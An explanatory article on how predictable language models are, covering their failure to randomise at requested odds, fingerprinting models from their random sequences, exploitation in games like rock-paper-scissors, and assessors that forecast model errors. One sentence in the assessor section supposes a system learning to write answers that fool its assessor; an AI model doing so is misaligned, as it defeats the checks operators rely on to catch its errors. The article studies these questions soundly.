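Bets at the requested odds test whether the model followed the request. They also detect the repeating pattern in the last row, which would pass a chi-square test because it has exactly the right share of ones. Bets at even odds test whether the answers resemble fair coin flips, which the model wasn't asked to produce here.

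Models often miss a requested probability by a wide margin. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) of Biostate AI asked models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 only twice in 100 calls. Once the requested probability passed 50 percent, it answered 1 nearly every time. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. Seven other models behaved similarly.

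This rule of always giving the more likely answer overrode strong preferences for particular words. When Yang and Zhang asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it strongly favoured "sun". When they reduced the requested probability of "sun" to 49 percent, the model never chose "sun".

A model that always gives the same answer is completely predictable, but how far it departs from the request depends on the percentage requested. If it always answers 0 when asked for 49 percent ones, a bettor at the requested odds gains 0.97 doublings per answer and reaches 20 units in five answers. When the request is for 1 percent ones, always answering 0 is nearly right, and the same bettor needs about 300 answers to reach 20 units.

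Models that fail to randomize can often still identify the correct policy. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which the best policy was to choose gene A 40 percent of the time and gene B otherwise. All five derived this policy in their reasoning and then almost always chose B.

### The number 7 and the missing repeats

Most people use aligned models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A base model is the model before this training, when it has learned only to predict text. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the two using Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model. They asked the base model and four aligned versions, each at two sizes, for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 separate answers from each.

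The aligned versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by West and Potts's measure, the aligned versions' answers were about ten times further from uniform, or more.

They then asked for ten numbers in a single reply. Every version's overall frequencies moved closer to uniform, and at the larger size three of the four aligned versions came closer than the base model. But the aligned versions rarely repeated a number. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only one list in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was zero for every aligned version and three for the base model, as expected from random draws.

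The shortage of repeats helps explain why the frequencies look better. A list of ten different numbers leaves out only one of the eleven, so a large collection of such lists is bound to look fairly uniform. A bettor sure that no number will repeat can divide their money equally among the numbers that haven't appeared yet. Over a list without repeats, this multiplies their money by 650. In practice, they should hold some back, since one repeat would bankrupt them.

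Llama 3.1 is an old model, but newer results partly agree. Abaskohi and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of three small models on the text and code problems in their benchmark. The base versions passed more often: 11.3 percent versus 2.8 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, 17.8 versus 16.6 for Ministral 3B, and 16.6 versus 13.3 for Qwen3.5 2B. (The paper's tables show losses from instruction tuning, although its text describes modest gains.) Alignment is only part of the explanation, because two of the three gaps are small and aligned models differ far more from each other, as the scores of Nemotron 3 Super and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show.

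West and Potts also found that when Llama models gave single numbers, the larger models' numbers were further from uniform than the smaller models'. The newer benchmark shows no clear effect of size. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 passed 17.7 percent of the problems and the 397-billion-parameter version passed 3.4 percent, but Llama 3.1 did better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

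Yang and Zhang saw models compensate for their earlier answers even more directly. When they asked for two answers in one reply, the first followed the usual all-or-nothing rule and the second often compensated for it. When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15 percent chance of being a 1, most models usually wrote exactly one 1, which independent draws would produce in only 35 percent of replies. If a model always wrote exactly one 1, someone betting on that at the requested odds could multiply their money by 2.9 with every reply.

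A common recommendation is to ask for several values at once. When Abaskohi and colleagues asked Nemotron 3 Super for ten values per call instead of one, its pass rate on text and code problems rose from 34.9 to 52.0 percent. But their test pools the values and ignores their order. If a model spreads the values in each list too evenly, the pooled values can fit the target distribution better than random ones would, even though each new value becomes easier to predict.

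### Recognising a model by its failures

Models' attempts at randomness differ enough to serve as fingerprints. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". They tested 237 configurations, which differed in temperature, standing instructions, numerical precision or whether someone had removed the model's safety training. They computed 57 statistics from each sequence, 31 of them from the NIST suite, and trained a classifier to recognise the configuration from these statistics.

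Given 32 new sequences, the classifier identified the right configuration 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time, and an existing method that Richardeau and colleagues adapted to the task reached at most 33 percent. The classifier was much worse at detecting configurations it hadn't been trained on. When these unseen configurations made up a tenth of the test cases, it detected 41 percent of them, and only 23 percent of the cases it flagged as unseen actually were.

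Richardeau and colleagues looked at the models' token probabilities to find out why the method works. For most pairs of symbols, one symbol was at least twice as likely as the other at more than three quarters of the positions. A bettor who could see these probabilities would gain at least 0.08 doublings on average at each such position at even odds. The models' biases therefore determine much of each sequence, and changing the temperature or instructions alters those biases enough for the classifier to detect.

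Passing more tests didn't make a model harder to recognise. Sequences of 0s and 1s passed 74 percent of the NIST tests on average, compared with 46 percent for other pairs of symbols, perhaps because binary sequences are common in training data. The classifier identified configurations about equally well from either kind of sequence. The sequences were at most 500 tokens long, while NIST recommends at least a million bits for several of its tests, so the pass rates are only a rough guide to how random the sequences were. This limitation doesn't affect the classifier, which only needs the statistics to differ between configurations.

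Guo and colleagues cite a stricter comparison by Karanjai and colleagues, who applied the full NIST suite in 2025. The best language model passed fewer than a third of the tests, while Python's ordinary pseudorandom generators passed more than 87 percent.

### Borrowing randomness from a program

Better prompt wording helps somewhat. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different probabilities, with 100 calls for each. Their score was the sum of the 101 gaps between the requested and the actual share of ones. A model that always gave the likelier answer would score 25, and a perfect sampler would score about 3, because 100 calls leave random error. Llama scored 25.4 when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 12.5 with the best of the wordings that stated both probabilities. The best wording differed between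 models, and longer reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help.

Xiao and colleagues then tried a method they call verbalised rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result, 0 or 1, along with the requested probability. The model accepts or rejects the flip, and after a rejection the program flips again. To get 30 percent ones, the model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent, so that accepted ones and zeros occur in the ratio 3 to 7.

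The model still has to make a random decision, but its errors affect the output less. If it accepts ones 53 percent of the time instead of 43, the final share of ones is 34.6 percent instead of 30, so an error of 10 percentage points becomes one of less than 5. Averaged over four wordings, the method reduced Llama's score from 19.8 to 6.1, and it also improved the scores of the other three models that Xiao and colleagues tested.

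Part of this improvement comes from the program. When the requested probability is 50 percent, the model should accept every flip, so it only repeats the program's random results. Xiao and colleagues measured how much the prompt contributes by always proposing a 1 and changing the numbers so that the model had to accept it at each of the 101 probabilities. Without the program's flips, the score was 11.9, which is better than asking directly but much worse than the full method. Explaining the correct formula to the model worsened the score to 18.5. Llama had mostly been using a wrong formula, and its errors had apparently improved the score.

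### Seeds that the model writes itself

Another remedy draws all its randomness from the model's own text. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2026) told models to write a random string first and derive the answer from it. Writing a string involves many random draws of tokens, so the string can contain much more entropy than a single answer. A model that gives one answer 97 percent of the time and another 3 percent of the time produces only 0.19 bits of entropy per answer. No calculation can turn that into an even choice among four options, which needs 2 bits.

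Some models favor certain characters or openings when asked for random strings. Guo and colleagues collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. The models could use 95 characters, but Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. In another of their experiments, a Qwen model began many of its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2".

Their solution is to have the model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order, and a 0 otherwise. If the two characters are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to come later, however uneven that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so

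Pr(1) = (1 − c)/2,

where c is the chance that the two characters are the same. With 29 equally common characters, the chance of a 1 is 48.3 percent. The model combines 16 such bits into a number between 0 and 1 and then converts it to the distribution that the user requested.

A shorter version of this procedure greatly improved the results on the medical questions. The share of correct answers at each position ranged from 24.1 to 26.2 percent. At uniform odds, a bettor's money would grow by 0.58 doublings per question with a direct request, 0.12 with one string and less than 0.001 with two. The remaining unevenness could easily be chance.

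The method also had the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. But for uniform numbers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the gap only from 0.72 to 0.14, and 200 random draws would rarely have a gap above 0.096.

The remaining errors come mostly from the strings. The model writes both strings in the same reply, so the second can depend on the first. Replacing them with strings generated by a program reduced the errors further. The method also takes many tokens per answer and fails if the model makes arithmetic mistakes.

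Someone who can read the strings before betting could predict the answers by doing the same calculation as the model, even if the answers' frequencies were perfect. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for passwords, cryptographic keys or anything with money directly at stake.

A model that can run code can more simply call a pseudorandom generator. Yang and Zhang report, without giving data, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distribution when asked to use code. If the model uses the generator's output unchanged, its answers are as hard to predict as that output. But Yang and Zhang point out that in a complicated task, a model may not notice that it needs a random choice.

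## How much does an opponent win by predicting a model's choices?

Some games reward unpredictable play, so an opponent's profit measures how much it can exploit a model's habits. In a 2026 experiment with six current models, opponents who had learned each model's habits earned 16 to 56 percent more than they would have against ideal play. A random-number tool reduced these gains to 14 percent or less, although some models often chose not to use it.

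### Each move is a bet

In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper is a bet that the other player will choose rock. It wins against rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and a model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent's average profit per round is then

r − s with paper, p − r with scissors, and s − p with rock.

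These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero. They are all zero only if each move has a probability of one third. A player who chooses this way in every round, whatever happened before, breaks even on average against any opponent. An opponent who knows the probabilities makes a profit on average against any other player.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. Two players are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't change theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both play each move with probability one third.

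Suppose a model plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper gains 0.25 units per round. A bettor who knows the probabilities and gets uniform odds, where a winning stake pays 3 for 1, gains

0.5 log₂(3 × 0.5) + 0.5 log₂(3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.085

bits per move, and typically needs about 51 moves to multiply their capital by 20.

An opponent who plays the game grows their capital more slowly than a bettor with the same knowledge, because the bettor can spread their money over all three outcomes. The opponent can choose how much to stake on each round but can play only one move. They do best by staking a third of their capital on paper, which makes it grow by 0.061 bits per round, so they need about 71 rounds.

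### An opponent that reads the model's probabilities

West and Potts had base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 play 500 games of ten rounds each. Before every round, an automated opponent read the model's token probabilities and played the move that would beat the model's most likely move. This opponent had much better information than someone who sees only the moves.

They also tested a version of hide-and-seek in which the model hides in one of seven places and the opponent searches one. A hider that chooses at random escapes six times out of seven. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the larger models (70 billion parameters).

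| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Aligned by imitating example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The opponent found Meta's version in 69 percent of hide-and-seek rounds, compared with 14 percent for a random hider. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent beat Meta's version in 67 percent of rounds and the base model in 49 percent.

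A bettor on the rock-paper-scissors games who knew the opponent's planned move and how often it won, tied and lost would gain 0.34 bits per move against Meta's version, typically turning 1 unit into 20 in about 13 moves. Against the base model, they would gain 0.13 bits per move and typically need about 34 moves.

The scores may understate how exploitable the models were, because beating the most likely move isn't always the best reply. If a model plays rock 45 percent of the time, scissors 40 percent and paper 15 percent, an opponent gains an average of only 0.05 units per round by playing paper, but 0.25 by playing rock.

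The aligned models gave a higher probability to their favourite move after a win or a tie than after a loss, which the base models didn't do consistently. An opponent who couldn't see the probabilities could therefore, in principle, look for rounds where a model was easier to predict, but would learn little from only ten rounds.

### A game with one large prize

In rock-paper-scissors, equal frequencies are ideal. Foster used a version of matching pennies that requires more thought, because one prize is larger than the others. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. These are the prizes when the large one is eight times the base prize of $10:

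| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The $80 prize makes Top look attractive, but in equilibrium Row plays it only half the time. If Row played it more often, Column could profit by always playing Right. Column, in turn, plays Left only one time in eight. Row then earns an average of $18.75 from either choice:

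80 × 1/8 + 10 × 7/8 = 10 × 1/8 + 20 × 7/8 = 18.75.

Foster also ran the game with the large prize at two and four times the base prize, and with base prizes of $100 and $1,000. Nobody paid the models anything. The models made each decision in a separate conversation that described a single game against "another participant". Three of the models have public weights: Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

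When the prize was eight times the base and the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies as Row. A bettor at even odds would have reached 20 units in about five or six choices. When the prize was four times the base, five of the models still chose Top more than 97 percent of the time, while Gemini chose it 64 percent.

When the prize was only twice the base, the game was symmetric and every model chose Top close to half the time overall. This balance came from Foster's shuffling of the prompts, since the other five models, like Gemma 4, nearly always took the first-listed action when playing Row.

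The models' reasoning shows that many of them knew the theory. Foster read 28 replies by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 from the games with the two larger prizes. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on a single action. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

Gemini's choices as Row and as Column also relied on inconsistent assumptions. In the Row replies Foster read, Gemini usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and it always played Right in the games with the two larger prizes. Two copies of Gemini playing each other for the $80 prize would therefore almost always play Top and Right, which gives Row $10 and Column $20.

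### Following stated probabilities

A model can fail at such a game because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it doesn't follow the right ones. To separate these problems, Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent or prizes. The prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 percent, and the other letter otherwise.

Without a source of random numbers, the models failed in the same way as those in Yang and Zhang's earlier tests. Whenever the two probabilities differed, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter after reasoning. Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840.

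Foster then offered the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. All six used it in nearly every decision, and usually chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what sampling error alone would produce. So the models could carry out a mixed strategy when they had the tool and someone else had chosen the probabilities.

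Letting the models see their earlier choices was less useful. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row, with a record of its previous ones. When the stated probability was 50 percent, five models chose each letter 45 to 55 percent of the time overall, but they switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. At even odds, betting on a switch would earn between 0.28 and 0.92 doublings per choice. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so an opponent could have worked out the tenth choice from the first nine.

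When the stated probability was one third, 44 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times. Independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences.

### Predictability and profit

In a game with unequal prizes, the natural baseline odds are the equilibrium probabilities. Even with those odds as the baseline, an opponent's profit depends on the prizes as well as on how predictable the choices are. The table gives three examples for the game with the $80 prize, assuming the opponent knows the player's probabilities.

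| Player's behaviour | Bettor's growth at equilibrium odds, in doublings per choice | Opponent's extra earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Row always plays Top | 1.00 | 33% |
| Column always plays Right | 0.19 | 7% |
| Column plays Left half the time, at random | 0.60 | 140% |

A Column player who always plays Right is completely predictable but loses little, because the equilibrium already requires Right seven times out of eight. Flipping a fair coin makes Column as hard to predict as possible, but it gives Row the $80 prize far too often. Row can then earn $45 on average by always playing Top, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

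Foster measured the actual profits by randomly splitting the replies to each version of the prompt into two halves. He used one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would have earned. The results are averages over both roles and all prizes. The last column shows how often the models used the random-number tool when the large prize was eight times the base.

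| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Choices made using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 93% |

Without the tool, Gemini lost the least, partly because always playing Right as Column is a mistake that loses little. Nemotron lost the most because, as Column, it chose the first-listed action 95.5 percent of the time. An opponent who could read the prompt would know when to play Top and collect the large prize.

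With the tool, Nemotron drew random numbers in most games but used the wrong probabilities. As Column, it played Left 31 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5 percent. Most of the opponent's remaining gain came from this error.

Gemma 4 had the opposite problem, using the tool in 98 percent of decisions in the symmetric game, where it didn't favor any action, but rarely when the prize was larger. Its overall frequencies ended up slightly further from equilibrium than without the tool. The opponent's gain still fell by more than half, because the tool removed the model's habit of taking the first-listed action in the symmetric game, which wasn't visible in the frequencies.

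The gains against Haiku and Luna with the tool were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the models were playing the equilibrium, because the opponent learned from only five replies to each version of the prompt. Foster calculated that an opponent who knew the exact probabilities might have gained as much as 14 percent against Haiku and 19 percent against Luna. He also designed this analysis after reading the replies, so an independent replication would be useful.

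Anyone who delegates such a choice to a model can avoid part of the problem by working out the probabilities beforehand and telling the model to use the tool to sample from them. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute because, in Foster's tests without reasoning, it pushed the choice probabilities towards one half even when the equilibrium was elsewhere.

### Opponents that learn during the game

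Foster's opponents learned from a sample of replies and then played one fixed action for each prompt. Other experiments use programs that adjust after every move. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots. The bots could see every previous move, while the model couldn't see any.

The model consistently lost when the prompt let it choose freely. Telling it to choose randomly helped, but the opposing bots still found patterns. When it first wrote a random string and used that to choose its move, its average score was close to zero.

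We would expect a random player to score near zero, but the test could miss a small bias. Over 100 games, a random player's score has a standard deviation of about 8 points. A model that played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each would lose 25 points on average to an opponent who knew this from the start, but the bots had to discover any such pattern during the match.

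Hiding the history also gave the bots fewer patterns to exploit, because the model's moves couldn't depend on whether it had won the previous round. But without the history, the model couldn't learn to exploit patterns in the bots' moves.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round games against 15 bots, with the full history visible to the models. Seven bots followed a fixed pattern, such as copying the opponent's last move, 90 percent of the time. The other eight looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and played to beat the move they predicted next. The researchers compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier study by Brockbank and Vul.

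Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 had higher overall win rates than the human players and found the bots' patterns sooner. The two hardest adaptive bots pushed the win rates of people and of GPT-OSS-120B below one third, the rate for random play. Those bots didn't exploit the two Gemini models or GPT 5.1, whose win rates stayed slightly above one third.

But these models' moves were partly predictable. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's next move from the history. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved an average likelihood of 0.491 on games not used to fit it, compared with 0.333 for always assigning each move a one-third chance. If this average is a geometric mean, as is usual for such scores, a bettor using the program at uniform odds would gain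 0.56 bits per move and reach 20 units in about eight moves.

A model can be this predictable and still win. The best reply to a bot with a fixed pattern is itself a pattern, and the model loses nothing by following it if the bot doesn't adapt. A high win rate therefore can't show that a player is unpredictable, because its opponents may just have failed to exploit its patterns.

### Are people harder to predict?

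People are also bad at randomising, and sometimes make almost the same mistakes as models. Foster adapted an experiment on people that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. In the original, 96 percent of people in Row's position chose Top when the prize was large, which is within the range of the six models.

The similarity may partly reflect training data. When the prize was four times a base of $100, Gemini mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its replies as Row, so it apparently recognised the experiment. The other models almost never mentioned either name, but they still chose Top about as often as people had.

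In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) looked for patterns in how players respond to wins and losses. They had six older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against each other and compared them with people from an earlier study. A player's next move depended detectably on the last result for 36 of 90 people (40 percent) and in 63 of 126 model runs (50 percent).

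People and models differed more in the kind of pattern they showed. Among the people whose moves depended on the last result, some tended to repeat a winning move and change a losing one, while others did the reverse. Many models shared the habit of switching, after a loss, to the move that their last one would have beaten, for instance from rock to scissors. GPT-4o and o1 did this more than 70 percent of the time. A bettor who gave this switch a 70 percent probability would gain at least 0.4 bits on each move after a loss.

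People also adapted their habits to the opponent better than the models did. Zheng and colleagues ran 50-round games against two bots, each of which followed a simple rule 80 percent of the time after a win or a loss. On average, people beat the first bot by 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4, even though that bot did not predict their choices.

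Wang and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are much better at this. The programs that best described the Gemini models tracked which move the opponent tended to play after each of its moves, while the one that best described people tracked only how often the opponent played each move. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does.

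Experience makes people less predictable. Foster cites studies in which professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties came closer to equilibrium than people in laboratory games. In those games, a group's choice frequencies often look close to equilibrium even though its individual members are predictable.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, as Foster feared. When his models played Row and reasoned without the random-number tool, two separate replies to the same prompt made the same choice at least 90 percent of the time, except for Gemini when the prize was four times the base. With the tool available, agreement fell to about half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, the rate for independent coin flips. Gemma 4's replies still agreed 98 percent of the time when the prize was largest, because the model hardly ever used the tool.

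## How well can outsiders forecast a model's ordinary answers and errors?

Someone who asks a language model a legal or medical question wants the right answer, and would like to know beforehand whether the model will give it. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues found in *PredictaBoard* (2025) that simple forecasting programs that see only the question usually do about as well as someone who knows only the model's average success rate. A few do clearly better, and a bettor could steadily make money from their forecasts.

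### How an assessor works

An assessor is a separate model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a given input. To build one, an evaluator gives the system thousands of questions with known answers and records which ones it gets right. A program converts the text of each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for questions with similar wording or meaning. A statistical method such as logistic regression then uses the record to learn a weight for each number. For a new question with embedding x, the forecast is

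a(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−b − w·x)),

where w contains the weights and b is a constant. This is the estimated probability that the system will answer correctly.

The assessor makes its forecast before the system runs, so an operator can refuse the question, send it to a better system or ask a person to check the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't let assessors read the system's answers, partly because a system could learn to write answers that fool the assessor. But assessors may use the system's internal activations, recorded as it reads the question.

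*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a phenomenon can look unpredictable until someone finds a better method or thinks harder. Its definition of unpredictability, which Pacchiardi and colleagues adopt, therefore includes a budget:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)].

Here v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails, p̂ is a forecast, and S is a measure of the forecast's error. The minimum is over all predictors that someone could build with a given amount of computing power, memory, time and data. For example, a formula that uses only the road's curvature can predict some of the six imaginary self-driving cars but not others.

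The definition has a simple betting version if S is log loss. Let c be the system's average success rate. Someone who always forecasts c has an average log loss of

H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c).

If bets settle at odds based on c, a bettor with the given budget can grow their money by at most H(c) − Q doublings per question.

A system that always fails has Q = 0 because anyone can predict it perfectly, so a ranking by Q alone would put it first. A bettor would earn nothing on it, since the baseline odds already account for the failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also score each system and its assessor together, by how many questions an operator could safely let through.

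### Forecasting 41 models

Pacchiardi and colleagues used 41 language models' recorded answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects and has up to ten options per question. The models are now old, and the most accurate, a version of GPT-4o, got 75 percent right. For each model, the researchers trained 12 assessors on some of the questions and tested them on others. Each assessor paired one of four kinds of embedding with one of three statistical methods.

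One of their scores is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Another, Winkler's score, is based on the squared error of the forecasts. It is 0 for an assessor that always states the model's average success rate and 1 for a perfect assessor. Most of the 492 pairs of model and assessor scored close to 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, some slightly above and some slightly below. The best scored about 0.7 and 0.15.

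The assessors that scored well were all forecasting accurate models. For inaccurate models, no assessor did better than predicting the model's average success rate every time, and more sophisticated embeddings made the forecasts worse, which suggests that the assessors were learning chance patterns in the training questions. One plausible reason is that a weak model often guesses among the options, so an assessor can learn little about which questions it will get right.

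The forecasts were less useful to an operator who can't tolerate many errors. At an error tolerance of 20 percent, the best pairs let the operator accept a large share of the questions, but this isn't hard when the model is right 75 percent of the time. At 10 percent, the share fell sharply, and at tolerances stricter than 5 percent it was almost zero. The forecasts were also worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems unlike those used for training.

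### Betting on right and wrong answers

We can convert an assessor's forecasts into bets, though Pacchiardi and colleagues placed none. An evaluator measures the model's average success rate, c, on earlier questions and uses it to set the odds. If the assessor gives the model probability a of being right, a bettor who follows that forecast multiplies their capital by a/c when the model is right and by (1 − a)/(1 − c) when it is wrong. If the assessor always forecasts c, the capital never changes.

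One test question concerned a Detroit shop owner who took cash into Canada without reporting it. The assessor gave GPT-4o a 35 percent chance of answering correctly, but GPT-4o got it right. At 75 to 25 odds, a bettor who followed the forecast would have lost 53 percent of their capital on that question. It was one of the five most surprising correct answers, which were mostly to long questions about law or engineering. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite the most confident forecasts of success were short and often looked easy.

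To see what the best scores are worth to a bettor, suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time. Its assessor gives it an 88 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 62 percent chance on the rest, and both probabilities are correct. The assessor would score about 0.67 and 0.15, close to the best in the benchmark. A bettor using these probabilities would grow their capital by 0.068 doublings per question, typically turning 1 unit into 20 after 64 questions and about 2 × 10²⁰ after 1,000.

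That would be overwhelming evidence that the model's errors aren't spread evenly over the questions. But an operator who accepted only the better half of the questions would still get wrong answers 12 percent of the time. That would be acceptable to an operator who tolerated a 20 percent error rate, but one who tolerated only 10 percent couldn't accept any of the questions.

An assessor can rank questions well and still lose money for a bettor who relies on its probabilities. If this assessor gave probabilities of 99 and 40 percent instead of 88 and 62, it would rank the questions the same way, but the bettor would typically lose half their capital every seven questions.

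To measure whether an assessor can tell which questions a model will fail on a new test, the evaluator has to set the odds by the model's average on that test. If the model averages 75 percent on an old test and 50 percent on the new one, a bettor offered odds based on the old average could profit just by expecting more failures overall.

### People and other models as forecasters

People aren't obviously better than simple programs at predicting a model's answers and errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that participants in Nicholas Carlini's forecasting challenge did only marginally better than random guessing at predicting GPT-4's performance.

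People can also misjudge how well they predict a system. In an experiment with 200 participants, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026, *Perceived System Predictability*) varied how random a system's text classifications were. More randomness made participants' predictions less accurate, but they didn't rate the system as less predictable. Explanations of the system's outputs changed how predictable it felt to participants but not how often they predicted correctly. To find out whether users can anticipate a system, evaluators therefore have to test users' predictions instead of relying only on their ratings.

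The small language models that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained as assessors weren't competitive with the simpler methods, even though a language model can work on the question itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a more encouraging 2022 study, in which Zhou and colleagues used small models to predict where larger ones would fail on certain tasks. Rejecting those cases nearly halved both errors and computation.

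A model might also forecast its own success. Unlike most outsiders, it has access to its internal state, but an outsider may have a long record of its past successes and failures. Two studies that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite suggest this record matters a great deal. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without showing them a specific answer. The models did fairly well but struggled with new kinds of tasks. In 2024, Schellaert and colleagues trained outside assessors on more than 100 tasks, which predicted success better than the models' own confidence did.

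These studies don't settle whether models have useful private knowledge of themselves, because the model and the outside forecaster had different information. A fairer test would be to bet on the model's forecasts at odds set by an outside program given the same record, as an auditor of stated probabilities would.

### Changes of mind

An outsider can also try to forecast how a model's opinion will change as it reasons. If a rational person expects further thought to raise their confidence from 60 to 70 percent on average, they should already be more than 60 percent confident. Their confidence should therefore have no predictable drift, which makes it a martingale, like a bettor's capital at fair odds.

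He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models answered forecasting questions, debated opinions from an internet forum called ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The score M is the slope in the regression

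change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief + error.

If beliefs are a martingale, M should differ from zero only by chance. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so high starting beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones. M averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum's opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

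The pattern was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate set-ups had a score significantly different from zero.

Suppose anyone can buy or sell a ticket priced at the model's current belief in a claim. If M is 0.103 and a belief of 0.5 doesn't change on average, a trader who buys the ticket at 0.90 can expect to sell it for about 0.94 at the next stage, without knowing whether the claim is true. How quickly the trader's money could grow also depends on how much the changes in belief vary around their average, which M doesn't measure.

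He et al. interpret positive scores as belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of what one already thinks. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain these scores, because if a starting belief is rated too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall, which lowers the score. But a positive score can also mean that the first statement was too cautious. A model that begins with "probably" and ends with "almost certainly" may have understated its view at the start instead of overstating it at the end.

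Accuracy can help distinguish these explanations. On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, which supports the entrenchment explanation. He et al. describe this relationship as causal, but a comparison across set-ups can't establish that, even with their adjustments for differences between models and prompts. They acknowledge that they didn't show the same relationship for paper reviews.

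### Behaviour in new conditions

The forecasters discussed so far could learn from questions or situations much like the ones they had to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in conditions the observer has never seen. They assume the agent chooses what is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the original environment. Even with these generous assumptions and unlimited data, the observer often can't tell what the agent will do in the new conditions.

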